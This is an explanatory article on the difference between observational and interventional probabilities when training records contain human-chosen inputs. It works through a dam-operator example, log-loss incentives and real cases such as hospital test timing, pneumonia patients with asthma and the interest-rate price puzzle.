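# Conditioning versus intervening when training data contains human-chosen inputs

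## What is the difference between observing a person's choice and setting it?

Many data sets used for forecasting are records of human decisions. A hospital's files contain the treatments doctors chose and the patients' outcomes, and a retailer's contain the prices managers set and how much customers then bought. The files omit some of the reasons for those choices. A system trained on such records may predict outcomes very well when people keep making decisions as they did before, but be badly wrong about what would happen if someone fixed the decision in advance. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, treats these as separate questions and uses different notation for each. The two answers can even have opposite signs. For example, a measure that prevents harm can appear in the records to cause it.

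A *predictor* is a system, such as a regression with three coefficients or a large neural network, trained to give the probability of an outcome from given inputs. An input is *human-chosen* if a person, the *chooser*, decided the value that appears in the training records, as with a treatment, a price or a driving manoeuvre. Choosers rarely decide at random. Each has a *policy*, a rule for deciding that can be written as the probability of each choice given what the chooser knows. A doctor who gives a drug to nine in ten of her frail-looking patients has a policy, even if she could not state it.

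*Private information* is whatever the chooser knew and used that is missing from the records. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention a judge's or care worker's impression of a person's demeanour, which can sway a decision even though no one measured it. Whether information is private depends on who holds the data. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a patient's DNA, which affects how well a drug works. A physician who has the test result will use it in prescribing, but for anyone who lacks it, the result is an unexplained source of variation.

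A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the choice and the outcome. Private information is often a confounder, because people making important decisions look for facts that bear on the outcome. But it isn't always one: if a manager cuts a price because her favourite number is nine, her reason is missing from the records but affects customers only through the price. Some confounders are in the records. A patient's age, for example, may affect both the prescription and the recovery.

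### Seeing and setting

The standard illustration is a barometer. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, first presented in 1994) compares a report that someone read a certain value off the instrument with a report that someone forced the instrument to that value. Probability theory has one basic operation for taking in new information, Bayesian conditioning, which discards every case that conflicts with the information and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning only on the statement "the barometer reads x" gives the same answer for both reports. But someone who forces a barometer to a low reading learns nothing about whether a storm is coming.

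Pearl added a second kind of conditioning with its own symbol, do(x). The *observational conditional*, P(y | x), is the probability of outcome y among cases where the chooser was observed to pick x. The *interventional distribution*, P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if something outside the usual process sets x, whatever the chooser would have done. Ordinary training on records is meant to estimate P(y | x), so Bareinboim and colleagues put supervised learning on the lowest level of a three-level hierarchy, the level of seeing. The second level covers questions about doing, such as whether the car will avoid an accident if I brake hard. The third covers questions about what would have happened in a past case if someone had acted differently.

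Defining "setting" exactly requires a model of how the variables get their values. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) defines such a model by a probability distribution over background factors and an equation for every other variable, which computes its value from the background factors and other variables in the model. Drawing an arrow into each variable from everything that appears in its equation gives a *causal graph*. The operation do(x) replaces the chosen variable's equation with the constant x and leaves all the other equations alone. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in this altered model.

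Setting a choice removes the arrows into that variable from the graph and keeps the arrows out of it, so the choice still affects other variables but no longer depends on its usual causes. This assumes that the other equations stay the same, which is plausible when someone turns a valve but less so when the people affected notice the change and adjust to it.

In the earlier paper, Pearl also gives an equivalent formulation, which adds an extra parent to the chosen variable that acts as a switch. When the switch is set to "idle", the usual causes determine the choice, and when it is set to "do(x)", the choice is x regardless of those causes. Records of people making their own choices all come from the idle setting, so a predictor can fit them perfectly without having been trained on a single case from the do(x) setting.

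### A dam and an unrecorded storm

Suppose a dam operator decides each day whether to open a gate (x = 1) or keep it shut (x = 0). Opening it early makes room in the reservoir, which makes a flood in the valley below (y = 1) less likely. The operator hears about storms upstream (u = 1), but the log records only the gate's position and whether the valley flooded. The storm is therefore private information, and it is a confounder because it affects both the operator's decision and the chance of a flood.

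The figures in the example are invented, but real operators often use forecasts to guide releases, as Turner, Xu and Voisin (2020) note in *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States*. They also note that data on how and when operators apply forecasts remain undeveloped. Researchers have therefore had to infer the practice. *Inferring the forecast-use signatures of 300 dams across Western United States* estimates forecast use season by season for more than 300 dams.

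Suppose storms come on 20% of days. The operator opens the gate with probability 0.9 on storm days and 0.1 on other days. The graph has arrows from storm to gate, from storm to flood, and from gate to flood. The expected counts over 10,000 days are as follows.

| Weather and gate | Days | Chance of flood | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, open | 1,800 | 0.40 | 720 |
| Storm, shut | 200 | 0.80 | 160 |
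| No storm, open | 800 | 0.02 | 16 |
| No storm, shut | 7,200 | 0.05 | 360 |

Opening the gate helps in both kinds of weather. It halves the risk in a storm and more than halves it otherwise.

The log, however, has no weather column, so anyone using it has to merge the rows. The gate was open on 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 days, and 720 + 16 = 736 of them had floods, so P(y = 1 | x = 1) = 736 / 2,600, or 28.3%. The gate was shut on 200 + 7,200 = 7,400 days, and 160 + 360 = 520 of them had floods, so P(y = 1 | x = 0) = 520 / 7,400, or 7.0%. Floods are about four times as common after the gate was opened as after it was kept shut.

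For the interventional distribution, start from the probability of a whole day's events, which is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(u, x, y) = P(u) · P(x | u) · P(y | x, u)

The middle factor is the operator's policy. Pearl shows that intervening on a variable amounts to striking its factor out of the product, which is the algebraic counterpart of cutting the arrow from storm to gate. What remains, summed over the two kinds of weather, is

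P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u) · P(y | x, u)

With the gate set open, this is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.096, or 9.6%. With the gate set shut, it is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20%.

So in the log, flooding is 21 percentage points more common when the gate is open, although setting it open reduces flooding by about 10 points. The reversal comes entirely from the difference in how many of the days are stormy. Storms make up 1,800 of the 2,600 days with an open gate, about 69%, but only 200 of the 7,400 days with a shut one, under 3%. Those shares depend on the operator's policy as well as the weather. Setting the gate leaves the share of stormy days at 20% in either position, because moving a gate does not change the weather.

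It would be a mistake to call 28.3% a wrong number. For a farmer in the valley who looks up, sees the gate open and knows nothing else, it is the correct probability of a flood, and a good reason to move the cattle. The operator's behaviour is evidence about the sky, and the farmer is right to use it. The same number becomes an error when it goes to an engineer who wants to know what a standing order to open the gate would do. If the engineer compares 28.3% with 7.0% and orders the gate shut for good, floods rise from 12.6% of days, the rate under the operator, to 20%. (A standing order to open it would bring the rate down to 9.6%. The example leaves out the value of stored water, which is presumably why nobody gives that order.)

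More data will not help the engineer either. If the log covered ten million days instead of ten thousand, a predictor given only the gate's position would converge more closely on 28.3%. The problem comes from what the log leaves out and from who was moving the gate. Testing the predictor on more days from the same log would not reveal this, because the same operator chose the gate's position on those days too.

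### When the two probabilities agree

The observational and interventional answers sometimes agree. Pearl gives a sufficient condition for this, which is that once the choice is known, its causes carry no further information about the outcome. An operator who knows nothing about the weather meets this condition. Suppose the dam is unchanged and the operator still opens the gate on 26% of days, but now picks the days without regard to storms. Storms then occur on 20% of the days in both columns of the log, and the flood rates are 9.6% and 20%, exactly the interventional values.

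The difference also disappears within each row of the table. On a stormy day with the gate open, the chance of a flood is 40%, whether the operator opened the gate or an inspector overruled him. If the log had a column for storms, a predictor could learn the four flood probabilities directly, and weighting them by how common storms are would give the right answers. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software agents that learn from logs of past actions. A model with no causal machinery can learn the interventional distribution if it has the full state as input, nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states.

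A clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows why that last proviso about coverage matters. Patients' ages run evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and physicians choose between two treatments. They give the better one only to patients aged 0.8 and above, and the worse one to everybody else. Patients below 0.4 recover on the better treatment, while the worse one works only below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. Nobody who received the better treatment was young enough to benefit from it, so its recovery rate in the records is zero, compared with 37.5% for the worse one. The better treatment would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the worse one would cure 30%.

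As in the dam example, the clinic's records reverse the ranking, making the better treatment look worse, but this is harder to correct. The dam's operator sometimes keeps the gate shut in a storm and sometimes opens it in fine weather, so adding a column for storms would be enough to correct the log. Adding each patient's age to the clinic's records would reveal a problem with the comparison but not settle which treatment is better, because the records include no young patients who received the better treatment.

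### Why the distinction matters to AI safety researchers

Some AI safety researchers care about this because they want predictors that can warn of an action's consequences before anyone takes it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of specific harms from a candidate action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail that mistook 28.3% for the effect of opening the gate would block the safer option. Their predictor is meant to model people, including people who plan and deceive. The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* instead urges more work on AI systems that contain no models of people, arguing, among other things, that knowing what humans approve of and where they make mistakes makes a faulty system harder to check and more dangerous. One proposal in that spirit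 is to give the AI the human decisions as part of the scenario. But a predictor trained on the log still models the operator, even though the question already supplies the operator's action and would seem to need nothing but hydrology to answer. Asked whether the valley will flood if the operator opens the gate tonight, it answers 28.3%, a figure that also depends on operators hearing about storms and on how they respond.

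## What does a predictor learn about the people who made the choices?

The figure of 28.3%, the flood rate after the dam operator opened the gate, mixes facts about the river with facts about the operator. A little algebra separates them. Among days with the gate in position x, the flood rate is an average over the kinds of weather u:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | u, x) · P(u | x)

The first factor belongs to the river: how often it floods in given weather with the gate in a given position. The second is the probability of that weather given what the operator did, and Bayes' rule expands it:

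P(u | x) = P(x | u) · P(u) / P(x)

Here P(u) is how common weather u is, P(x) is how often the operator picks position x overall, and P(x | u) is his policy. The interventional distribution uses P(u) in place of P(u | x), so it does not depend on his policy.

In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) write both distributions in this form, using integrals instead of sums, for software that learns from logged decisions. There too, the two distributions differ only in how they weight the hidden variable.

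The comparison assumes that the river behaves the same way in given weather whoever moves the gate. Dawid and Didelez (2010) call such assumptions stability conditions in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, and stress that reasoning from recorded decisions to new ones requires some assumption of this kind.

### A different operator on the same river

Suppose the operator retires, and his successor opens the gate as often during storms, but on half of the calm days instead of a tenth. The river, the gate and the weather are unchanged. Storm days now make up 0.18 / 0.58 of the days with an open gate, or 31%, down from 69%. The flood rate after opening is 0.31 × 0.40 + 0.69 × 0.02, or 13.8%. A predictor trained on the successor's log would learn a flood rate less than half the rate it would learn from his predecessor's log.

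The table varies only the operator's habit on calm days.

| Chance of opening on a calm day | Storms among open-gate days | Flood rate after opening | Flood rate after keeping shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 28.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 9.6% | 20.0% |

The interventional values are 9.6% and 20% in every row. The learned rates match them only in the last row, where the operator opens equally often in all weather.

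Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, found the same dependence in a simulated hospital. They generated 24-hour records of a health marker under different rules for when to treat, trained models on each set, and used each model to score the same test patients halfway through the day. An ordinary model forecasts the marker's course under whatever treatment usually follows. Its risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifted by 0.083 on average when the training records came from a second treatment rule instead of the first. The scores of a model with the same form, but fitted to forecast the course without further treatment, shifted by 0.001. This stability depended on assumptions, chiefly that the clinicians used no unrecorded information bearing on the outcome. Under a third rule, which violated the assumptions, the no-further-treatment model's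 scores shifted by 0.128.

### Why training favours the operator's number

Predictors of this kind usually train on log loss, which for each case is −ln of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If one predictor has an average loss one nat higher than another's, the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes are lower by a factor of e, about 2.7, on (geometric) average.

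Write q(y | x) for the predictor's answer. Its expected loss on the records splits into two parts:

expected loss = [loss of P(y | x) itself] + Σ P(x) · KL(x)

KL(x) = Σ P(y | x) · ln[P(y | x) / q(y | x)]

The first sum runs over gate positions and the second over outcomes. The first part of the loss does not depend on q. KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional and the predictor's version of it, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on the records therefore gives the observational conditional, which reflects the operator's habits.

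To see the size of the incentive, take a predictor that gives the interventional values and score it on the original log:

- Gate open: 0.283 · ln(0.283 / 0.096) + 0.717 · ln(0.717 / 0.904) = 0.140
- Gate shut: 0.070 · ln(0.070 / 0.200) + 0.930 · ln(0.930 / 0.800) = 0.066

The gate is open on 26% of days, so the interventional predictor's average penalty is 0.26 × 0.140 + 0.74 × 0.066, or about 0.085 nats per day. This raises its loss to 0.428 nats, compared with the best achievable loss on this log of 0.343. A predictor that ignored the gate and predicted 12.6% every day would score 0.378, so on these records, using the gate's true effect gives worse predictions than ignoring the gate. Over 10,000 days the penalty adds up to about 850 nats, far more than enough to influence any training procedure.

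The objective has no term for the operator. The predictor has an incentive to capture his habits only because his choices reveal the weather, and that incentive shrinks as they reveal less. The same calculation gives 0.026 nats on the successor's log, and it would give zero on the log of an operator who ignored the weather.

### How much of the chooser ends up in the predictor?

A predictor can reach a low loss with very different amounts of knowledge about the operator. It might only store a number that depends on his policy. It might estimate his private information, so that an outsider could read the probability of a storm from one of its internal quantities. Or it might model how he reasons, including what he wants, what he has heard, and how he uses both to decide.

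A predictor that sees only the gate can be a table with two entries, 28.3% and 7.0%. The operator's policy affects these numbers, but the table contains no description of the policy, and nobody could recover the policy from it. Even someone who knew the river and the climate perfectly could learn from the 28.3% only that the operator is nine times as likely to open the gate in a storm as in calm weather. Opening rates of 0.9 and 0.1 fit, and so do 0.45 and 0.05. Someone who did not know the river could learn even less, because the two entries also fit a valley in which opening the gate causes floods and the operator decides by tossing a coin.

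This changes if the log also shows whether a school upstream closed early and whether a ferry company cancelled its evening crossing, and if these two decisions and the operator's are independent once the weather is fixed. Three yes-or-no records give a table with eight cells, which has seven free numbers because the shares must sum to one. The hidden-weather explanation also has seven unknowns: how common storms are, and the chance of each decision in each kind of weather. With only two records there would be five unknowns and three free numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved that three such records determine the unknowns for a hidden variable with two values, except for combinations that make up a vanishing share of the possibilities. The theorem assumes that the number of kinds of day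 is known. If there are two, the table determines how common each is and how each decision-maker behaves on it, but not which kind to call stormy. The gate and the flood could not be two of the three records, because the gate affects the flood directly.

That result concerns what someone could work out from perfect knowledge of the table. Training rewards a predictor for working it out when the log also includes context. Suppose the log includes the date, and every spring the operator routinely makes room for snowmelt, opening the gate on 80% of calm days and 90% of stormy ones. In summer he opens it on 5% of calm days and 90% of stormy ones. If storms are equally common in both seasons, an open gate in spring means a 22% chance of a storm and a 10% chance of a flood, while an open gate in summer means 82% and 33%. A predictor lowers its loss by learning what the operator normally does, because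 his choice tells more about the weather when it departs from habit. With a hundred recorded facts instead of one, storing a separate number for every combination soon becomes impractical, and the efficient way to predict is to keep an internal estimate of the weather and update it with each fact.

Repeated choices and free text reveal more, because each new decision by the same person, or each new word in the operator's handover note, is another observation of whatever he knew. Trained networks do build such running estimates. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the move text of 16 million online chess games, with no player ratings in the input. A linear readout of the larger network's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy,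 compared with 69.3% for a readout of the same network with random weights. The network also uses the estimate. When Karvonen pushed its activity in the low-skill direction, its win rate against a weak engine fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. Skill is a fact about the players rather than something they knew about the board, but the network inferred it from many choices in a row, as a predictor would infer a storm.

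*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the handover note, with a model trained on prose-like text governed by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear readout of the model's activity recovered a noisy version of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight states at each word.

When agents interact, a predictor can form separate estimates for each one. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on synthetic sequences from two agents that respond to each other. Linear readouts recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about each agent's hidden state almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent, the network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way to those that the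 new belief implied. The paper also proves that any two intertwined sequences can be written as two agents responding to each other, so finding separate beliefs does not show that a network has singled out people as such. When one agent's actions were hidden, beliefs about the two agents could no longer be separated, so the networks needed about 27 dimensions on average for most of their activity, compared with 16 when everything was visible. Logs of human decisions are usually incomplete in this way, so the part of a predictor that concerns the chooser may be hard to isolate.

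### Predicting a choice without sharing its reasons

The evidence for models of reasoning is weaker. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as input and predicts the move a player with that rating would make, mistakes included. They collected over a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Readouts for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate whatever the rating, so the network still represents threats that a novice overlooks when it predicts the novice's move. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that the network retains the knowledge a novice would need to avoid the error, but not how the original network arrives at a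 blunder.

Similar caution applies to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Pirolli and co-authors, Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and it predicted them better than the specialised models for each task. Pirolli and co-authors doubt whether such prediction explains cognition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur had to make a whole series of choices without a person's earlier choices to go on, its behaviour departed substantially from people's, and in some runs it failed to adapt at all after the rewarded option switched. A person's own recent choices evidently contain much of the information a predictor needs for the next one, and a predictor can use them without reproducing the process behind them.

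Choices alone also cannot show even a perfect learner what a person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (whatever turns wants into actions, biases included). It shows that even if an observer knows the person's policy completely, every reward function remains possible, because some planner will turn it into that policy. The dam operator may want to prevent floods and choose well, or want to cause floods and choose badly every time. Both explanations predict the same log, so log loss cannot distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either, because reversing both the wants and the planner barely lengthens the description, and some absurd explanations, such as that the operator values doing exactly what he does,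 are shorter than the sensible one.

A predictor may still model the reasons behind people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that goals usually describe a task more compactly and robustly than a list of actions does, particularly when the task involves planning. A predictor that has to cover many situations may therefore learn to represent goals. But the choices alone don't ensure that those goals are the ones people have.

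### Choosers who select on expected benefit

Economists' standard explanation of why choices carry private information is the Roy model, named after a 1951 article by A. D. Roy, in which people choose whatever they expect to serve them best. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) states the usual modern form of the rule: a person takes part in a programme if the perceived benefit exceeds the subjective cost. *Efficient semiparametric estimation of marginal treatment effects with genetic instrumental variables* (2026) describes a generalised version, in which each person has an unobserved reluctance to take a treatment, and the treatment's effect may vary with that reluctance. A person's choice then reveals something about both how the treatment will affect them and how they would have fared without it.

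The dam example fits this account if the operator values the water he loses by opening the gate. Opening it cuts the flood risk by 40 percentage points in a storm and by 3 on a calm day. Suppose he measures the value of the lost water in the same units and opens the gate only when the cut in risk is larger. If the water is worth 10 points, he opens the gate in every storm and never on calm days. The flood rate after opening is then 40%. Opening cuts the risk by an average of 40 points on the days he does it, but would cut it by an average of only 10.4 if he did it every day. After a wet winter, the reservoir is full and the lost water is worth only 2 points, so he opens the gate every day, and the flood rate after opening drops to 9.6%. A predictor trained on his log therefore learns a flood rate that changes with the value of water, even though that value doesn't affect the river.

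His original habits, opening the gate with probability 0.9 in storms and 0.1 in calm weather, could come from a cost that varies from day to day, lying below 40 points on nine days in ten and below 3 on one day in ten. They could also come from a fixed cost of 10 points and a weather report that is wrong one day in ten. The log is consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, and an operator in an identical valley has perfect reports, the average benefit on the days when the gate is opened is 40 points with perfect reports and 28.6 with fallible ones. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that gates work better in the valley with perfect reports. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows more generally that errors in the choosers' assessments can by themselves make a treatment's effect on the treated differ between groups that stand to gain equally.

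Selection on benefit can make the chosen action look worse or better than it is. At the dam, opening looks bad because it helps most on days that are dangerous anyway. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the action looks better than it is. A simulated agent must reach a goal either by a short corridor beside lava or by a longer, safe route. The expert who supplies the training records can sense the wind and moves forward along the corridor only when it is favourable, so in the records moving forward never ends in the lava. A learner that cannot sense the wind treats the corridor as a safe shortcut, takes it in all winds and sometimes ends up in the lava. Moving forward looks safer than it is because it helps most when conditions are already good. One can't tell which way the records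 are biased without knowing what the choosers were responding to.

### When conditioning is the right tool

The observational conditional is the right answer when the new choice will be made in the same way as the recorded ones, by the same kind of chooser with the same information and policy, and without interference from the person asking. For example, a hospital manager may want to know how many intensive-care beds next month's patients on a certain drug will need. Doctors will keep giving the drug to the patients they consider sickest, and those patients will fill the beds, so a forecast that removed the effect of the doctors' judgement would get the number wrong.

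*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) lists the situations in which this stops working. In one, the model is used in a place or time where treatment patterns differ from those in its training data. In another, clinicians use it to advise patients about their risk under alternative treatment plans. The first can arise unnoticed, even for a forecaster who never meant to ask about interventions. When the dam's new operator takes over, a predictor that still gives the old figures of 28.3% and 7.0% loses 0.035 nats a day relative to the best possible forecast. The interventional values did much worse on the old log, but now they lose only 0.026. Neither pair matches the correct forecasts under the new operator, which are 13.8% and 8.6%. If the change in habits had been smaller, the old figures would still have done better than the interventional values.

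The operator has heard whether a storm is coming, so unlike people watching him, he learns nothing new about the weather from his own decision. On a stormy night he has to compare a 40% risk with the gate open to an 80% risk with it shut, and he needs neither the 28.3% nor the 9.6% figure.

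## Where has this misled predictions from real records?

Hospital records also contain inputs that people choose, much like the dam's gate. A doctor decides whether to order a laboratory test and at what hour, often because of something about the patient that nobody writes down. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well those decisions alone predicted survival. They studied 272 kinds of test and 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. They counted patients as survivors if the records showed them alive three years after that year ended.

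The first analysis considered only whether a test was ordered, ignoring its result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The tests did not cause the deaths; doctors had ordered them for patients they were worried about. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol measurements and prostate screening, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. So whether a test was associated with higher or lower survival depended on why doctors order it.

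The researchers then compared how well a test's results and the time the doctor ordered it predicted survival. For 210 kinds of test, they could use two consecutive tests on the same patient. One model received the results, and another received the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. For 174 of the 210 kinds, at least one of these models predicted survival better than a model using only age, sex and race. Among those 174, timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 (68%).

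The white blood cell count, which rises in bacterial infections and falls when bone marrow fails, is one example. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Survival was lower still, at 78.9%, among patients with a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, because doctors rarely repeat the test that soon unless they believe the patient is ill.

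The hour of a test depends on more than worry about the patient. Hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for ward rounds, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes, so a 4 am sample often means only that the patient was staying in hospital. When Agniel and colleagues separated inpatients from everyone else, some but not all of the association with the hour disappeared. Some test results also vary over the day for biological reasons, but the same review describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose that researchers first attributed to the body clock and later traced at least partly to heavier sampling of the sicker patients.

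The timing of a test, like the position of the dam's gate, is a good predictor until somebody changes how it is chosen. Agniel and colleagues remark that no doctor would delay a test to save a patient's life, but a hospital could change a model's predictions this way by accident. If it moved its ward rounds to the evening, and the blood draws with them, a model trained on the old timetable would rate its inpatients as healthier from the first day. Agniel and colleagues expected that even an accurate survival model might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. They deliberately kept their models simple, so their counts measure how much information timing carries by itself. A model that also had diagnoses and prescriptions would probably gain less from timing.

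Current clinical models have the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a predictor that uses 39 blood measurements. Doctors rarely order all 39 at once, and they often order a test because they suspect something, so the gaps in a patient's record are informative too. The researchers trained a separate network to fill in the missing values. The predictor could still partly distinguish measured values from filled-in ones, so its input contained information about the doctors' choices. The researchers ran control analyses to measure how much this information contributed.

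Choices also determine which patients a researcher studies. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the standard scale anaesthetists use to rate health) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1). A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore keep a disproportionate number of sick ones.

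*Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives an example in which selecting patients by billing code distorts a comparison of treatments. Suppose a researcher compares patients with a sepsis code who received albumin with those who received crystalloids, which are cheaper fluids. Because albumin is expensive, patients who receive it are more likely to be given a sepsis code. Patients on crystalloids get the code only if they are severely ill, so albumin looks better than it is.

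### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, published as *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

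The project did not use the networks on patients because a program that learns readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the networks, recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the project's doctors. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real because they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They would have admitted most such patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

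Asthma is not a human-chosen input, since nobody decides that a patient will have it. The choice is the care, and the 46 recorded facts about each patient do not include it. In the dam's log the choice is present and the reason for it is missing, whereas here the log has the reason and lacks the choice. The algebra is similar. If a stands for asthma, c for the care a patient receives and y for death,

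P(y | a) = Σ P(c | a) · P(y | a, c)

The first factor, the doctors' policy for patients with asthma, can reverse the ranking. As an invented example, suppose these patients have a 25% chance of dying if treated at home and 8% in intensive care, and doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. About 9% of the patients with asthma in the records will then have died. In the real data set that Caruana and colleagues analysed, 10.9% of all patients died, so patients with asthma would look safer than average. A hospital that sent them home because of the 9% would raise their risk to 25%. The admission decision depends on P(y | a, do(home)), which a model cannot estimate if its data omit the care patients received.

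As with the dam's log, good accuracy on held-out cases did not reveal this problem. The team found the rule because one of the methods they were testing happened to produce rules that a person could read. They assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and could have corrected them for asthma, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about other patterns the networks might have learned that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight on asthma and change its sign.

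The case was a near miss and caused no deaths. The explanation also rests on the doctors' knowledge of their own practice, and nobody could check it against the data because the data had no record of care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few for pairs of facts. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it also learned that asthma lowers risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, though nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s. A doctor can delete any of these curves or redraw it, for example so that asthma raises the risk, but neither repair recovers the missing quantity from the data. Deleting the asthma curve gives a patient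 with asthma the same risk as an otherwise similar patient without it, and redrawing the curve replaces the model's estimate with the doctor's judgement.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care doctors actually give.

### Interest rates and inflation

Central banks raise interest rates to slow spending and bring inflation down. Yet *Interpreting the macroeconomic time series facts* (Sims, 1992) found that rate increases tended to predict high inflation in several countries. Economists call this the *price puzzle*, and according to Leeper and Roush (2003), it appears in both simple correlations and elaborate statistical models.

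A likely explanation is that central bankers raise rates when they see inflation coming, much as the dam operator opens the gate when he hears of a storm. Prices then rise less than they otherwise would, but they still rise. Leeper, Sims and Zha (1996) concluded that a large part of the movement in interest rates and similar instruments is a systematic reaction to the state of the economy. They pointed out that good central banking should look like this, and that this is also why the effects of policy are so hard to find in the historical record.

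Unlike the engineer at the dam, who had no copy of the weather report, researchers studying the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, can read the forecasts prepared for its decision-makers. Before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, the Fed's staff forecast growth, inflation and unemployment in a document known as the Greenbook, which the Fed publishes years later. Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, used these forecasts to remove the effect of the Fed's foresight from data on its decisions between 1969 and 1996.

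They first used minutes, transcripts and internal memos to establish what change in the federal funds rate the committee had intended at each meeting, because this market interest rate, which the Fed steers, also moves for reasons other than the Fed's decisions. They then fitted a regression to predict the intended change from the staff forecasts, the revisions to those forecasts since the last meeting and the existing level of the rate. They took the part that the regression could not predict as their measure of the Fed's action. They estimated how prices respond to a rise of one percentage point in this measure, and repeated the estimate with cruder measures.

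| Measure of the rate rise | Producer prices four years later |
|---|---|
| Change in the actual rate | about 1% higher |
| Intended change only | similar to the actual rate |
| Actual rate, forecasts removed | 1.9% lower |
| Intended change, forecasts removed | 5.9% lower |

The regression explained only 28% of the variation in the intended rate changes, but removing that part changed the estimated effect of higher rates on prices from a small rise to a large fall. A reader of the raw record would have concluded that higher rates do not reduce prices. The largest estimated fall in industrial production also grew, from 2.4% to 4.3%.

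The Fed was raising rates in 1977 and 1978, so the period looks like tightening in the raw record. But the Fed was forecasting rapid growth and high inflation, and it raised rates by less than it usually did under such forecasts. Romer and Romer's measure corrects for the forecasts, so the period counts as loosening.

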